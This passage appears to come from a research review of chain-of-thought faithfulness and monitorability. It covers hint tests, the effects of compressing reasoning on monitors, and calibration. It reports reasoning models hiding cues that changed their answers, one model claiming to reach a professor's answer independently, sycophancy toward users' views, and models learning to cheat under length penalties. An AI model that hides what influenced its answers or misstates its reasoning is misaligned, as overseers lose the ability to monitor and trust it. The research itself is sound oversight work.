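Models trained to reason don't always disclose what influenced their answers. Young tested 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The written hints changed 10,276 answers, the same ones Young used to compare classifiers. According to the strictest classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Neither model size nor reasoning length explained the differences. OLMo-3-7B wrote the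 longest reasoning, typically 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged the hint in 56.9% of cases, while GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote 951 tokens and acknowledged it in 84.9%. Young attributes the differences to training methods, which is plausible but uncertain because the 12 models differ in many other ways.

Someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint. Using a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that a final answer leaves out most of the working, including any discussion of the hint.

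### Five scores for DeepSeek-R1

Researchers have published very different figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 reports a hint.

| Evaluation | Responses counted | What counted as reporting the hint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta, default prompt | All | Any of a list of words | 32.3% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Answers that changed because of a hint | A language model's judgment | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | Answers that changed to the hinted option | A statement that the cue changed the answer | 59% |
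| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 | Answers that changed to the hinted option | The hint served as a reason for the answer | 74.8% |
| Young, text patterns and a panel of models | The same answers | A matching phrase, or a majority vote of the panel | 94.8% |

The last two scores come from the same 1,193 responses, so the classifier alone accounts for the 20-point gap between them. The other gaps have several possible causes. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, for instance, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two experiments.

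The wording of hints could change which kinds of influence seem most hidden. Anthropic found that DeepSeek-R1 was faithful only 19% of the time across a group of more worrying hints, including one saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. In Young's experiment, a hint about unauthorised access had the highest acknowledgement rate, averaging 79.4% across the 12 models. Young's version explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have made it easier to mention.

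Young's classifiers disagreed most about responses that mention an opinion without treating it as a reason. In one illustration, the model notes that a professor suggested B, then writes, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The text patterns count this as acknowledging the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't because the response presents the professor's view as incidental. Among the 2,034 cases with an expert's opinion, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement where Claude Sonnet 4 found none in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in two.

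The stricter judgment is better for a reader who wants to know why the model answered B. The model chose another option when it wasn't given the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The looser judgment suits a reader who only needs a warning, because any mention of the professor is a reason to check the answer. But a stricter classifier isn't always more accurate. In another of Young's illustrations, Claude Sonnet 4 generously read the phrase "expected format" as a reference to a hidden answer key.

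The choice of classifier can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with text patterns and the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. The ranking of prompts could change in the same way.

### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava also tested their claim that reasoning which omits a hint is often merely incomplete. A model's computation involves many factors at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. They argue that if this is why the hint is missing, letting the model write longer explanations should lead it to mention more hints.

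By a larger budget they mean more responses to the same question. They decided against forcing longer ones, because models may stop early or behave unnaturally when made to continue. Instead they sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the hinted option. If *n* responses switched and *c* of them mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

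> faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For a small Gemma model and a professor's opinion, the score approached 90% with 16 responses. The two small Llama models stayed below 50%. For hidden tags and black squares, extra responses made almost no difference to any of the three.

Even the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a user normally reads only one response. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 did, but the one the user read would omit the hint 87% of the time.

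The increase doesn't show that the omissions were harmless either. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steady rise fits incomplete explanations better than occasional honesty. But the chance of at least one mention can never fall as the number of responses grows, so the score would also rise if the model disclosed the hint at random. They also point out that the score rose for some kinds of hint and stayed flat for others. Random disclosure could produce that too, if the model almost never disclosed the kinds whose score stayed flat.

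Errors by the judge model may have inflated the rise. In a manual check, only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When a single mention is enough, each extra response adds another chance of a false one. The flat results for tags and squares suggest the judge wasn't finding mentions everywhere. It might still have made more mistakes about professors, since a response can easily bring up the professor without crediting the professor's opinion.

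Anthropic also found that chains of thought that left out the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity is unlikely to be the main reason for the omissions. Harder questions may have led to both more reasoning and more omissions.

### What hint tests can still show

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, even though it can leave out things that influenced the answer. The experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that it might.

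Whether a model discloses a hint seems to depend on how hard the hint is to use. A model can follow "the answer is B" without writing anything about it, but if it first has to work out what the hint says, it may need to do so in its chain of thought, where a reader can see it. In Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, 11 models from six families followed simple hints without disclosing them, at a rate well above baseline. The rate was close to baseline when using the hint required computation. Standard hint tests use simple hints, so their scores are a poor guide to whether a model could hide a complicated plan.

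Dhoot also separates how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals having done so. If model A follows 40% of misleading hints and hides a quarter of those, and model B follows 10% and hides all of them, both have a hidden influence on 10% of their answers. Model B still looks much worse on the usual hint test, which considers only the hints a model followed. Both rates matter when comparing prompts, because Mehta's reporting prompt appeared to reduce concealment but increase the number of hints followed.

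Some reasoning shows signs of the influence without stating it plainly. In one response that Dhoot quotes, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out that the answer should be A, then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." A careful reader would suspect that the model had a reason other than biology for favouring D.

Researchers can still run hint tests on newer models, which still follow some misleading hints, but the results are harder to interpret because recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the model's reasoning may not have mentioned it, or the summary may have left it out. A change of prompt could also affect the summary and the reasoning differently, and outside researchers couldn't tell whether it had.

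An instruction to report influences in the final answer may be more useful for models whose reasoning is hidden than for models with visible reasoning, because users have few other ways to learn about a hint's influence. In Mehta's main experiment, the reporting prompt raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2.0% to 100%, though some of that increase may come from the word search.

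## Making the reasoning shorter

Every token of reasoning adds time and expense, so developers often want a model to reason briefly. But a brief chain of thought may leave out the steps that explain the answer. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026), which presents a method for compressing chains of thought, warns that shorter reasoning can be harder to audit and advises anyone who needs an audit trail to keep the original. A model prompted to be terse never writes a longer original that could be kept.

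Most of the evidence concerns models trained to be brief. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such training often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less robust across languages. They point out that the training changes the same parameters that hold these properties. A prompt changes no parameters, so this argument doesn't apply to prompts that ask for shorter reasoning, though brevity could still do harm in other ways.

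Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three small open models to use fewer tokens, then tested whether the shorter reasoning still helped an observer predict the model's answers and detect outside influences on them.

### Predicting answers from the reasoning

Their measure of faithfulness is normalized simulatability gain (NSG), from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The model under test answers a question. A second model, the predictor, is given the question and the answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the first model's reasoning and once with it.

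> NSG = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose the predictor guesses 70 of 100 answers correctly without the reasoning and 80 with it. The reasoning removes 10 of the 30 errors, so NSG is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. A score of 100% means the reasoning makes prediction perfect, and zero means it doesn't help. If the predictor guessed only 64 correctly with the reasoning, the reasoning would be misleading, and NSG would be −20%.

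Most of the questions describe a real person, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign. The similar question comes from the same data and differs in only one or two features.

NSG is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because any plausible explanation raises it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models). Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on any special knowledge the model had of itself.

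Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes in the model's answer that don't occur. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used three predictors from the earlier experiment. In that experiment, when the model's answer stayed the same, these three wrongly predicted a change 30% to 39% of the time without an explanation and about 15% to 20% of the time with one.

### Three kinds of length pressure

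Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained each model on competition mathematics in three ways:

- *ThinkPrune* cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens during training and rewards the model only if it has reached the correct answer by then.
- *L1* adds a target length to the prompt, such as "Think for 1000 tokens", and lowers the reward when the model misses the target in either direction.
- *Group length penalty* (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem and gives correct ones a higher reward the shorter they are relative to the others.

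Only L1 takes a target length from the prompt, and the model is trained to follow it, so the experiment is mostly evidence about training. Testing L1 at three target lengths gave five settings for each model, or 15 in all. The table shows the NSG for each setting.

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
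| GLP | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70%, and NSG fell from 38.4% to about 21%. But on Qwen3-8B, GLP shortened it by 65% and NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune cut 42% of the reasoning on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B with no loss of NSG. Much of the original reasoning was evidently not needed to predict what these models would do.

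Olmo3-7B had the largest losses under L1, probably mostly because of the training itself rather than the shorter reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the model averaged 1,231 tokens when prompted for 512 and 1,422 when prompted for 3,000, so it had hardly learned to follow the target. Its accuracy dropped from 92% to about 70% whatever the target. After GLP training, the same base model averaged a similar 1,467 tokens and still scored 90%.

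### Less consistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trace most of the loss in NSG to models answering the same question inconsistently. If a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, a predictor can be right at most 60% of the time. They estimated the highest possible NSG by sampling ten answers to each question and scoring a predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. For Olmo3-7B with a 3,000-token target, this maximum fell from 73.0% to 47.1%.

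The paper's clearest example is the diabetes task. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer followed glucose reliably. NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

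Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. These correlations are rough, because the settings cover only three models and three of the settings are the damaged versions of Olmo3-7B. But the conclusion also rests on Lewis-Lim and colleagues' estimate that the lower ceiling explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where NSG fell. The main exception is Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, where the ceiling explains only about a quarter of the loss. The original worry that short reasoning omits useful information is more plausible there.

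Inconsistency doesn't fully excuse the reasoning either. When a decision could easily have gone the other way, a faithful account would mention this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports no instance of a model doing so.

The reasoning was least useful on similar questions to which the model gave a different answer, which is where an observer would need it most. Even before training, showing the predictors the reasoning lowered their accuracy on these questions by 2 to 3 points. Training lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. One pair of questions described two women who differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo3-7B answered no for the first woman and yes for the second. In its reasoning about the first, it set genetic risk aside and relied on glucose, so all three predictors expected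 another no. Without the reasoning, all three correctly expected a yes. Shorter training targets can't be the source of this fault, since the model had it before training.

### Detecting an outside influence

Monitorability was better preserved than NSG. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). As in a hint test, the experimenter adds a cue, and a monitor judges from the chain of thought whether the cue influenced the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* had also raised the concern that pressure to shorten reasoning might remove important parts of it.

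> adjusted detection rate = share of cued answers flagged ÷ share of cued answers due to the cue (at most 1)
>
> monitorability = adjusted detection rate × √(share correctly cleared without the cue × share correctly cleared with it)

Suppose the cue raises the share of responses that give the cued answer from 20% to 60%. At least 40 of every 60 cued answers, or two-thirds, are due to the cue. A monitor that flags half of all cued answers has an adjusted detection rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75. If it also correctly clears 90% of the other responses, both with and without the cue, its score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags every response scores zero because it clears none.

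One set of cues tested sycophancy, for example by revealing the politics of a user who asked whether clean-energy tax credits were sound policy. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views. Acknowledging such an influence takes only a sentence, so even short reasoning can include it.

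The other cues were sentences in medical questions, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured one of the wrong options. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less. With L1 and a 512-token target, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The two models' reasoning concealed these cues in different ways. Among Qwen3-8B responses that gave the cued answer, the share whose reasoning ignored the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B's reasoning more often mentioned the colleagues but presented their view as support for a conclusion supposedly reached on clinical grounds, and the share of these responses rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count them as disclosures, the same problem that made Young's classifiers disagree.

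Lewis-Lim and colleagues argue that how much the reasoning is shortened relative to the original model's matters more than its absolute length. With a 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. L1 badly hurt Olmo3-7B's accuracy, so this difference may reflect damage from training as much as the degree of compression.

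Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that earlier tests of length penalties also gave mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect on monitorability, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues found that the penalties reduced it in toy tasks.

### Changing only the requested length

The L1 results contain something close to a test of prompting. Each base model has one L1-trained version, and only the number in its prompt differs between the three L1 settings. The two Qwen models did adjust their length to that number. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

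| Requested tokens | Tokens written on MATH-500 | Accuracy on MATH-500 | NSG | Effect of the colleagues' view on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 436 | 69% | 24.6% | +31 points |
| 1,000 | 752 | 75% | 24.3% | +28 points |
| 3,000 | 2,474 | 87% | 26.4% | +23 points |

The last column shows how much the cue raised the probability of the option it named.

Asking for less reasoning hardly changed Qwen3-4B's NSG, but the model followed the colleagues' view more often and its reasoning revealed the medical cues less well. Qwen3-8B's NSG was 30.6% with the 512-token request and 25.3% with the 3,000-token one. Training had nearly the opposite effect overall, lowering NSG and mostly sparing monitorability. This contrast suggests that the fall in NSG came from the training itself, while a request for very short reasoning can hide some influences.

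That reading is tentative because it rests on two small models, both trained to meet token targets. An ordinary model told to "be brief" may shorten its reasoning differently. Requests for the shortest reasoning also lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18 points, far more than ThinkPrune or GLP did, so a developer would have reason to avoid them anyway.

### Terse prompts without special training

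No published study appears to have tested the faithfulness of Chain-of-Draft, the terse style that was the most stable in StyleBench. *SEER* (2025) tested a similar prompt, which asked models to reason "as concisely as possible". The prompt shortened most models' reasoning and had mixed effects on accuracy, but the study doesn't show whether the shorter reasoning was more or less faithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* by asking models for either "concise" or "comprehensive" explanations. They inserted a word into each question and checked whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. In one case, a man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to judge whether he was outdoors. At first, the model was almost certain that the text left this open. When they added the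 word "greyish" to describe the building, the model switched to 93.8% confidence that he was outdoors, and its explanation never mentioned the word.

Their analysis shows why simply counting such mentions favours long explanations. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer. An explanation that repeats the whole question mentions all 20 and scores perfectly, but it also mentions the 80 that made no difference, so a reader can't tell which words mattered. A concise explanation that mentions 12 of the 20 and only 8 of the 80 would score 60% but be far more informative. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a score that accounts for how often explanations mention each kind of word, across the concise and comprehensive prompts.

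Short explanations can also be more useful than long chains of thought. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen3 models gave to users averaged 135 words and their chains of thought averaged 722, yet the explanations had consistently higher NSG. The prompt asked the models to include the important factors in their explanations, so the advantage may come from that request rather than from brevity. Across eight commercial models, longer reasoning was correlated with slightly less useful explanations, but the correlations were tiny, between −0.02 and −0.06, and harder questions could account for them.

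Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, provide better evidence that disclosure needn't take more words. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write reasoning from which a second model could tell whether a cue had changed the first model's answer. With reinforcement learning alone, the average chain of thought grew from 137 words to 187. When they had the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning and trained it on the rewrites, the average was 133 words, and the reasoning revealed more about cues that had not appeared in training. After training, the model wrote sentences such as "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The method worked poorly for cues that argued against an option.

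Prompting improved monitorability much less than training did. Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B four different instructions, and the best raised their monitorability score by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 for training. That instruction was a description of the test, including the fact that a related question might add or remove evidence or hints. As in Mehta's experiment, telling the model what kind of influence to look for worked better than a general request for completeness, in this case for an exhaustive account of its reasoning.

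### Legibility and coverage

Terse notes can lack *legibility*, meaning a person can't follow the text, or *coverage*, meaning the text leaves out some of the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, where a language model grades each on a scale from 0 to 4.

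The legibility and coverage grades are independent. A complete proof in a language the user can't read gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage. A clear paragraph that skips the main calculation gets a high grade for legibility and a low one for coverage. When Emmons and colleagues removed paragraphs from good reasoning, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed legible. When they encoded the text, legibility fell sharply.

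A terse style could make reasoning hard to read or leave some of it out. The Sketch-of-Thought solution to 3x + 7 = 22 contains all the working, but without a key, a reader has to work out what a, b and c stand for. The note "Glucose prediabetic, so no" is easy to read but omits how the model weighed the patient's other risks. Length pressure can also affect legibility in less obvious ways. In the experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, some models under a length penalty learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese.

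On difficult tasks, the five ordinary reasoning models that Emmons and colleagues tested averaged 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. Apparently no one has published these scores for models prompted to reason tersely.

High scores wouldn't show that terse reasoning was faithful. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak, in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, study how short an explanation can become while still justifying the correct answer. An explanation can meet that standard even if the model reached the answer another way. Coverage has the same limit, because a short clinical argument could be clear and complete without mentioning the colleagues whose opinion had changed the model's answer. Emmons and colleagues also grade only correct answers, so their method would leave out the cases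 in which a misleading cue had led the model to a wrong one.

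## Reasoning that explores alternatives and backtracks

Terse reasoning leaves out alternatives the model considered and dropped, and remarks that it isn't sure. Slow thinking includes them, as the model considers alternatives, checks itself and backtracks. Reasoning models do this by default, and Yoon and colleagues found that it made their stated confidence a better guide to correctness. Ordinary models gained some of the same benefit when the prompt included three examples of slow thinking, which is the clearest evidence so far that a prompted style can improve calibration.

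### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The experiment compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The other four contain harder multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, divided into mathematics and other subjects.

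The researchers prompted every model to reason to an answer, then assess its confidence by reviewing its thinking, and finally choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers made them do so by adding the sentence "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process" to their reasoning.

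Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on every calibration score in 33 of 36 settings. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this, because on NonambigQA the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The ordinary models were mostly overconfident. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model with the same base, used a wider range, though its confidence rarely fell below 55%.

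In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues trace this to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it had to choose the closest one, because the missing answer indicated a probable mistake.

The count of 33 is slightly too high. The paper's appendix shows a fourth exception: R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also give QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode identical figures, to three decimal places, for accuracy and all three calibration scores on all six sets. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The main finding doesn't depend on that set. In a separate test where the models chose a phrase with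 no number attached, Qwen3's figures differ from QwQ's, and turning on Qwen3's thinking mode lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079.

The confidence scale mattered as much as the reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184 when it stated a bare probability instead of choosing a confidence class. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested with probabilities had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts, although all four still had a higher AUROC. Someone who asks a reasoning model for a percentage can therefore expect its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones better than an ordinary model's would, but can't assume it will be less overconfident.

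### Straightening the reasoning into a line

To see how confidence develops, Yoon and colleagues interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen at many points while it worked out which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model answered Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence rose when its reasoning added a supporting detail, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again once the model had ruled him out.

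Across the two factual sets, the reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as they wrote, but the ordinary models showed no such trend. Plain step-by-step reasoning didn't help the ordinary models' calibration on NonambigQA, where their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, gave it back to the model and asked again for an answer and a confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA:

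| Reasoning the model received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Straightened into a line | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Making the reasoning linear barely changed accuracy but nearly quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE), to about the level the model had with no reasoning. Explicitly thinking about confidence contributed little to calibration. On NonambigQA, removing it lowered the ECE slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187, while making the reasoning linear raised the ECE to 0.341.

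GPT-4.1 made the last two kinds of edit, and its edits changed more than their labels suggest. One question was which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The original reasoning suggested Denmark, went through Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and ended "fairly confident" in Denmark. The straightened version linked the order to Denmark and its royal family in a few sentences. The edit removed the hedges and most of the text as well as the alternatives.

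The ECE of 0.161 therefore combines several effects. GPT-4.1 worked from reasoning that already lacked the assessment of confidence, so the fair baseline is probably 0.063. Removing hedges raised the ECE to 0.109, and straightening raised it to 0.161. If the effects simply add up, removing the alternatives and backtracking accounts for about half of the rise, though part of that half may be due to the shorter text.

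Removing the hedges also changed the content of the reasoning. The model had written, "I don't recall any orders named Elephant from those countries." GPT-4.1 changed this to a statement that no such orders exist, adding a claim that wasn't in the original reasoning. Some of the added overconfidence may come from changes like this one.

AUROC also rose without the hedges, which is odd. Yoon and colleagues say the model gained an advantage because it now used almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%. But using fewer levels creates more ties, which raises AUROC only if the finer distinctions were misleading. The hedges seem to have kept the model's overall confidence realistic while making it a worse guide to which answers were right. Alternatively, GPT-4.1's broad knowledge of trivia may have led it to make correct reasoning sound firmer than incorrect reasoning.

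These edits are also a perturbation test of stated confidence. The model's accuracy barely changed, but its confidence depended on the text it had just read. When a slow-thinking model writes that it has considered Pericles and ruled him out, that passage can affect its stated confidence even if it doesn't affect the answer.

### Slow-thinking examples in the prompt

Everything so far concerns a trained habit. To test prompting, Yoon and colleagues put three random samples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning about other TriviaQA questions in the prompts of three ordinary models. The table compares the resulting ECE on TriviaQA with the ECE from other prompts they tried.

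| Prompt | Qwen2.5 | GLM-4 | EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence in one turn | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.130 |
| Answer first, confidence in a second turn | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.118 |
| Four candidate answers, each with a confidence | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| Four steps, with a confidence after each | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.115 |
| Three slow-thinking examples | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.096 |
| *A reasoning model with the same base* | *0.042* | *0.029* | *0.104* |

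The examples lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all three models, and GLM-4 and EXAONE did at least as well as their trained counterparts. On NonambigQA, GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.126 with the examples, compared with 0.209 for GLM-Z1.

This is strong evidence for an effect of style, because each model's weights stayed the same and higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. Qwen2.5's accuracy was 70.9%, the same as with the two-turn prompt that Yoon and colleagues use as their baseline. EXAONE's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.8%, which would have made it more overconfident if its stated confidence hadn't changed.

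The models' confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, rose from 0.714 to 0.784 for Qwen2.5, from 0.631 to 0.796 for GLM-4 and from 0.712 to 0.798 for EXAONE. A uniform drop in confidence would have left AUROC unchanged.

The choice of baseline makes the effect look larger than it might be in practice. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, but it was already 0.084 when the model gave its answer and confidence in one turn. On NonambigQA, EXAONE had a slightly lower ECE when it stated its confidence after each of four steps (0.269) than with the slow-thinking examples (0.279), though its AUROC was higher with the examples.

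Asking for alternatives wasn't enough to improve calibration. When prompted for four candidate answers, the models listed alternatives, but their ECE was higher than with the plain one-turn prompt in all three cases. Perhaps a model has to reason through the alternatives, as R1-Distill-Qwen did with Pericles, before they improve its calibration.

The experiment has no control prompt with three examples of linear reasoning. The slow-thinking examples also lengthen the model's reasoning, show it how to treat trivia questions and set a cautious tone, and any of these could have helped. Length alone is probably not the explanation, because adding "Wait," to the end of reasoning models' chains of thought to make them continue didn't reliably improve calibration. But those models were already thinking slowly, so extra length might still help ordinary models.

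Yoon and colleagues tested both the edited reasoning and the prompt examples only on factual questions, with models from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) suggests that newer models may behave differently on other tasks. It recorded the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. Calibration changed relatively little on TriviaQA, but on logic problems Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472. Other experiments have also found that longer thinking can increase overconfidence.

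### Whether hedges predict mistakes

If slow thinking improves calibration partly through phrases such as "I'm not sure", a reader might treat those phrases as warnings. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested how well they work. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 responses from 15 small open models, some of which also take images, for nine behaviours, including admitting uncertainty, correcting an earlier step and considering alternatives. For each behaviour, the researchers computed

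> lift = share correct when the behaviour is present − share correct when it is absent

On the text benchmarks, 25% to 53% of the reasoning models' responses included expressions of uncertainty, compared with 4% to 10% of the comparison models' responses. Responses with these expressions were correct 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for those without, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. For models that take images, accuracy was 16.1 points lower when responses included expressions of uncertainty.

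Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning amplifies a behaviour that isn't associated with success. For calibration, however, a negative lift is desirable, because honest hedges should be more common when the answer is wrong. But the difference is small, and a reader who trusted only the text responses without hedges would still be misled about 35% of the time.

Much of the signal in hedging also seems to come from the difficulty of the question. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared its hedged and unhedged attempts at the same problem. In the reasoning version, hedged and unhedged attempts were about equally accurate, with a 0.6-point difference that could easily be due to chance. In the ordinary version, which hedged less often, hedged attempts were 9.4 points less accurate. A reasoning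 model's hedge may therefore be a sign that the question is hard, but not much evidence that the particular attempt is wrong. Such hedges are still useful for choosing which answers to check, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question.

When the reasoning model attempted the same problem several times, the attempts that corrected an earlier step were 26.7 percentage points more accurate than those that didn't. The difference was only 4.8 points for considering alternatives. However, GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the attempts, so it may have been more likely to recognise a correction when it led to that answer.

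That problem is much worse for the behaviour Nyandwi and colleagues call confidence calibration, meaning that a response's certainty matches the strength of its reasoning. On the text benchmarks, 99.6% of responses with this label were correct, compared with 20.0% of those without it. But a model that gives a wrong answer and says it is unsure is also well calibrated. GPT-4o labelled 30.8% of wrong responses as admitting uncertainty, but only 0.6% as calibrated. It seems to have applied the calibration label largely according to whether the answer was correct, so the difference in accuracy isn't good evidence that calibrated language leads to right answers.

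The researchers also tried two instructions on the reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter model. One told it to express doubt at every step and add caveats even when fairly confident. The other told it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant field of knowledge and recognise when information was missing.

| Prompt | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro mathematics | Accuracy, GPQA | Responses admitting uncertainty, MATH-500 |
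|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 84.8% | 58.4% | 49.1% | 55.0% |
| Doubt every step | 80.2% | 46.3% | 45.6% | 97.6% |
| Match confidence to the reasoning | 90.6% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 33.8% |

The differences on GPQA could be due to chance, but on the two mathematics sets constant doubt made the model less accurate. It also made the hedges useless as warnings, since almost every response contained one. The second instruction changed several things at once, so the gain may have come from identifying the field rather than from judging confidence better. Nyandwi and colleagues didn't ask for a stated probability, and the experiment doesn't show how either prompt affected ECE.

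### Whether hedges match internal confidence

A hedge can also be unfaithful, if the model sounds unsure when nothing in its computation is uncertain. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive each reasoning step sounded with estimates of the model's internal confidence:

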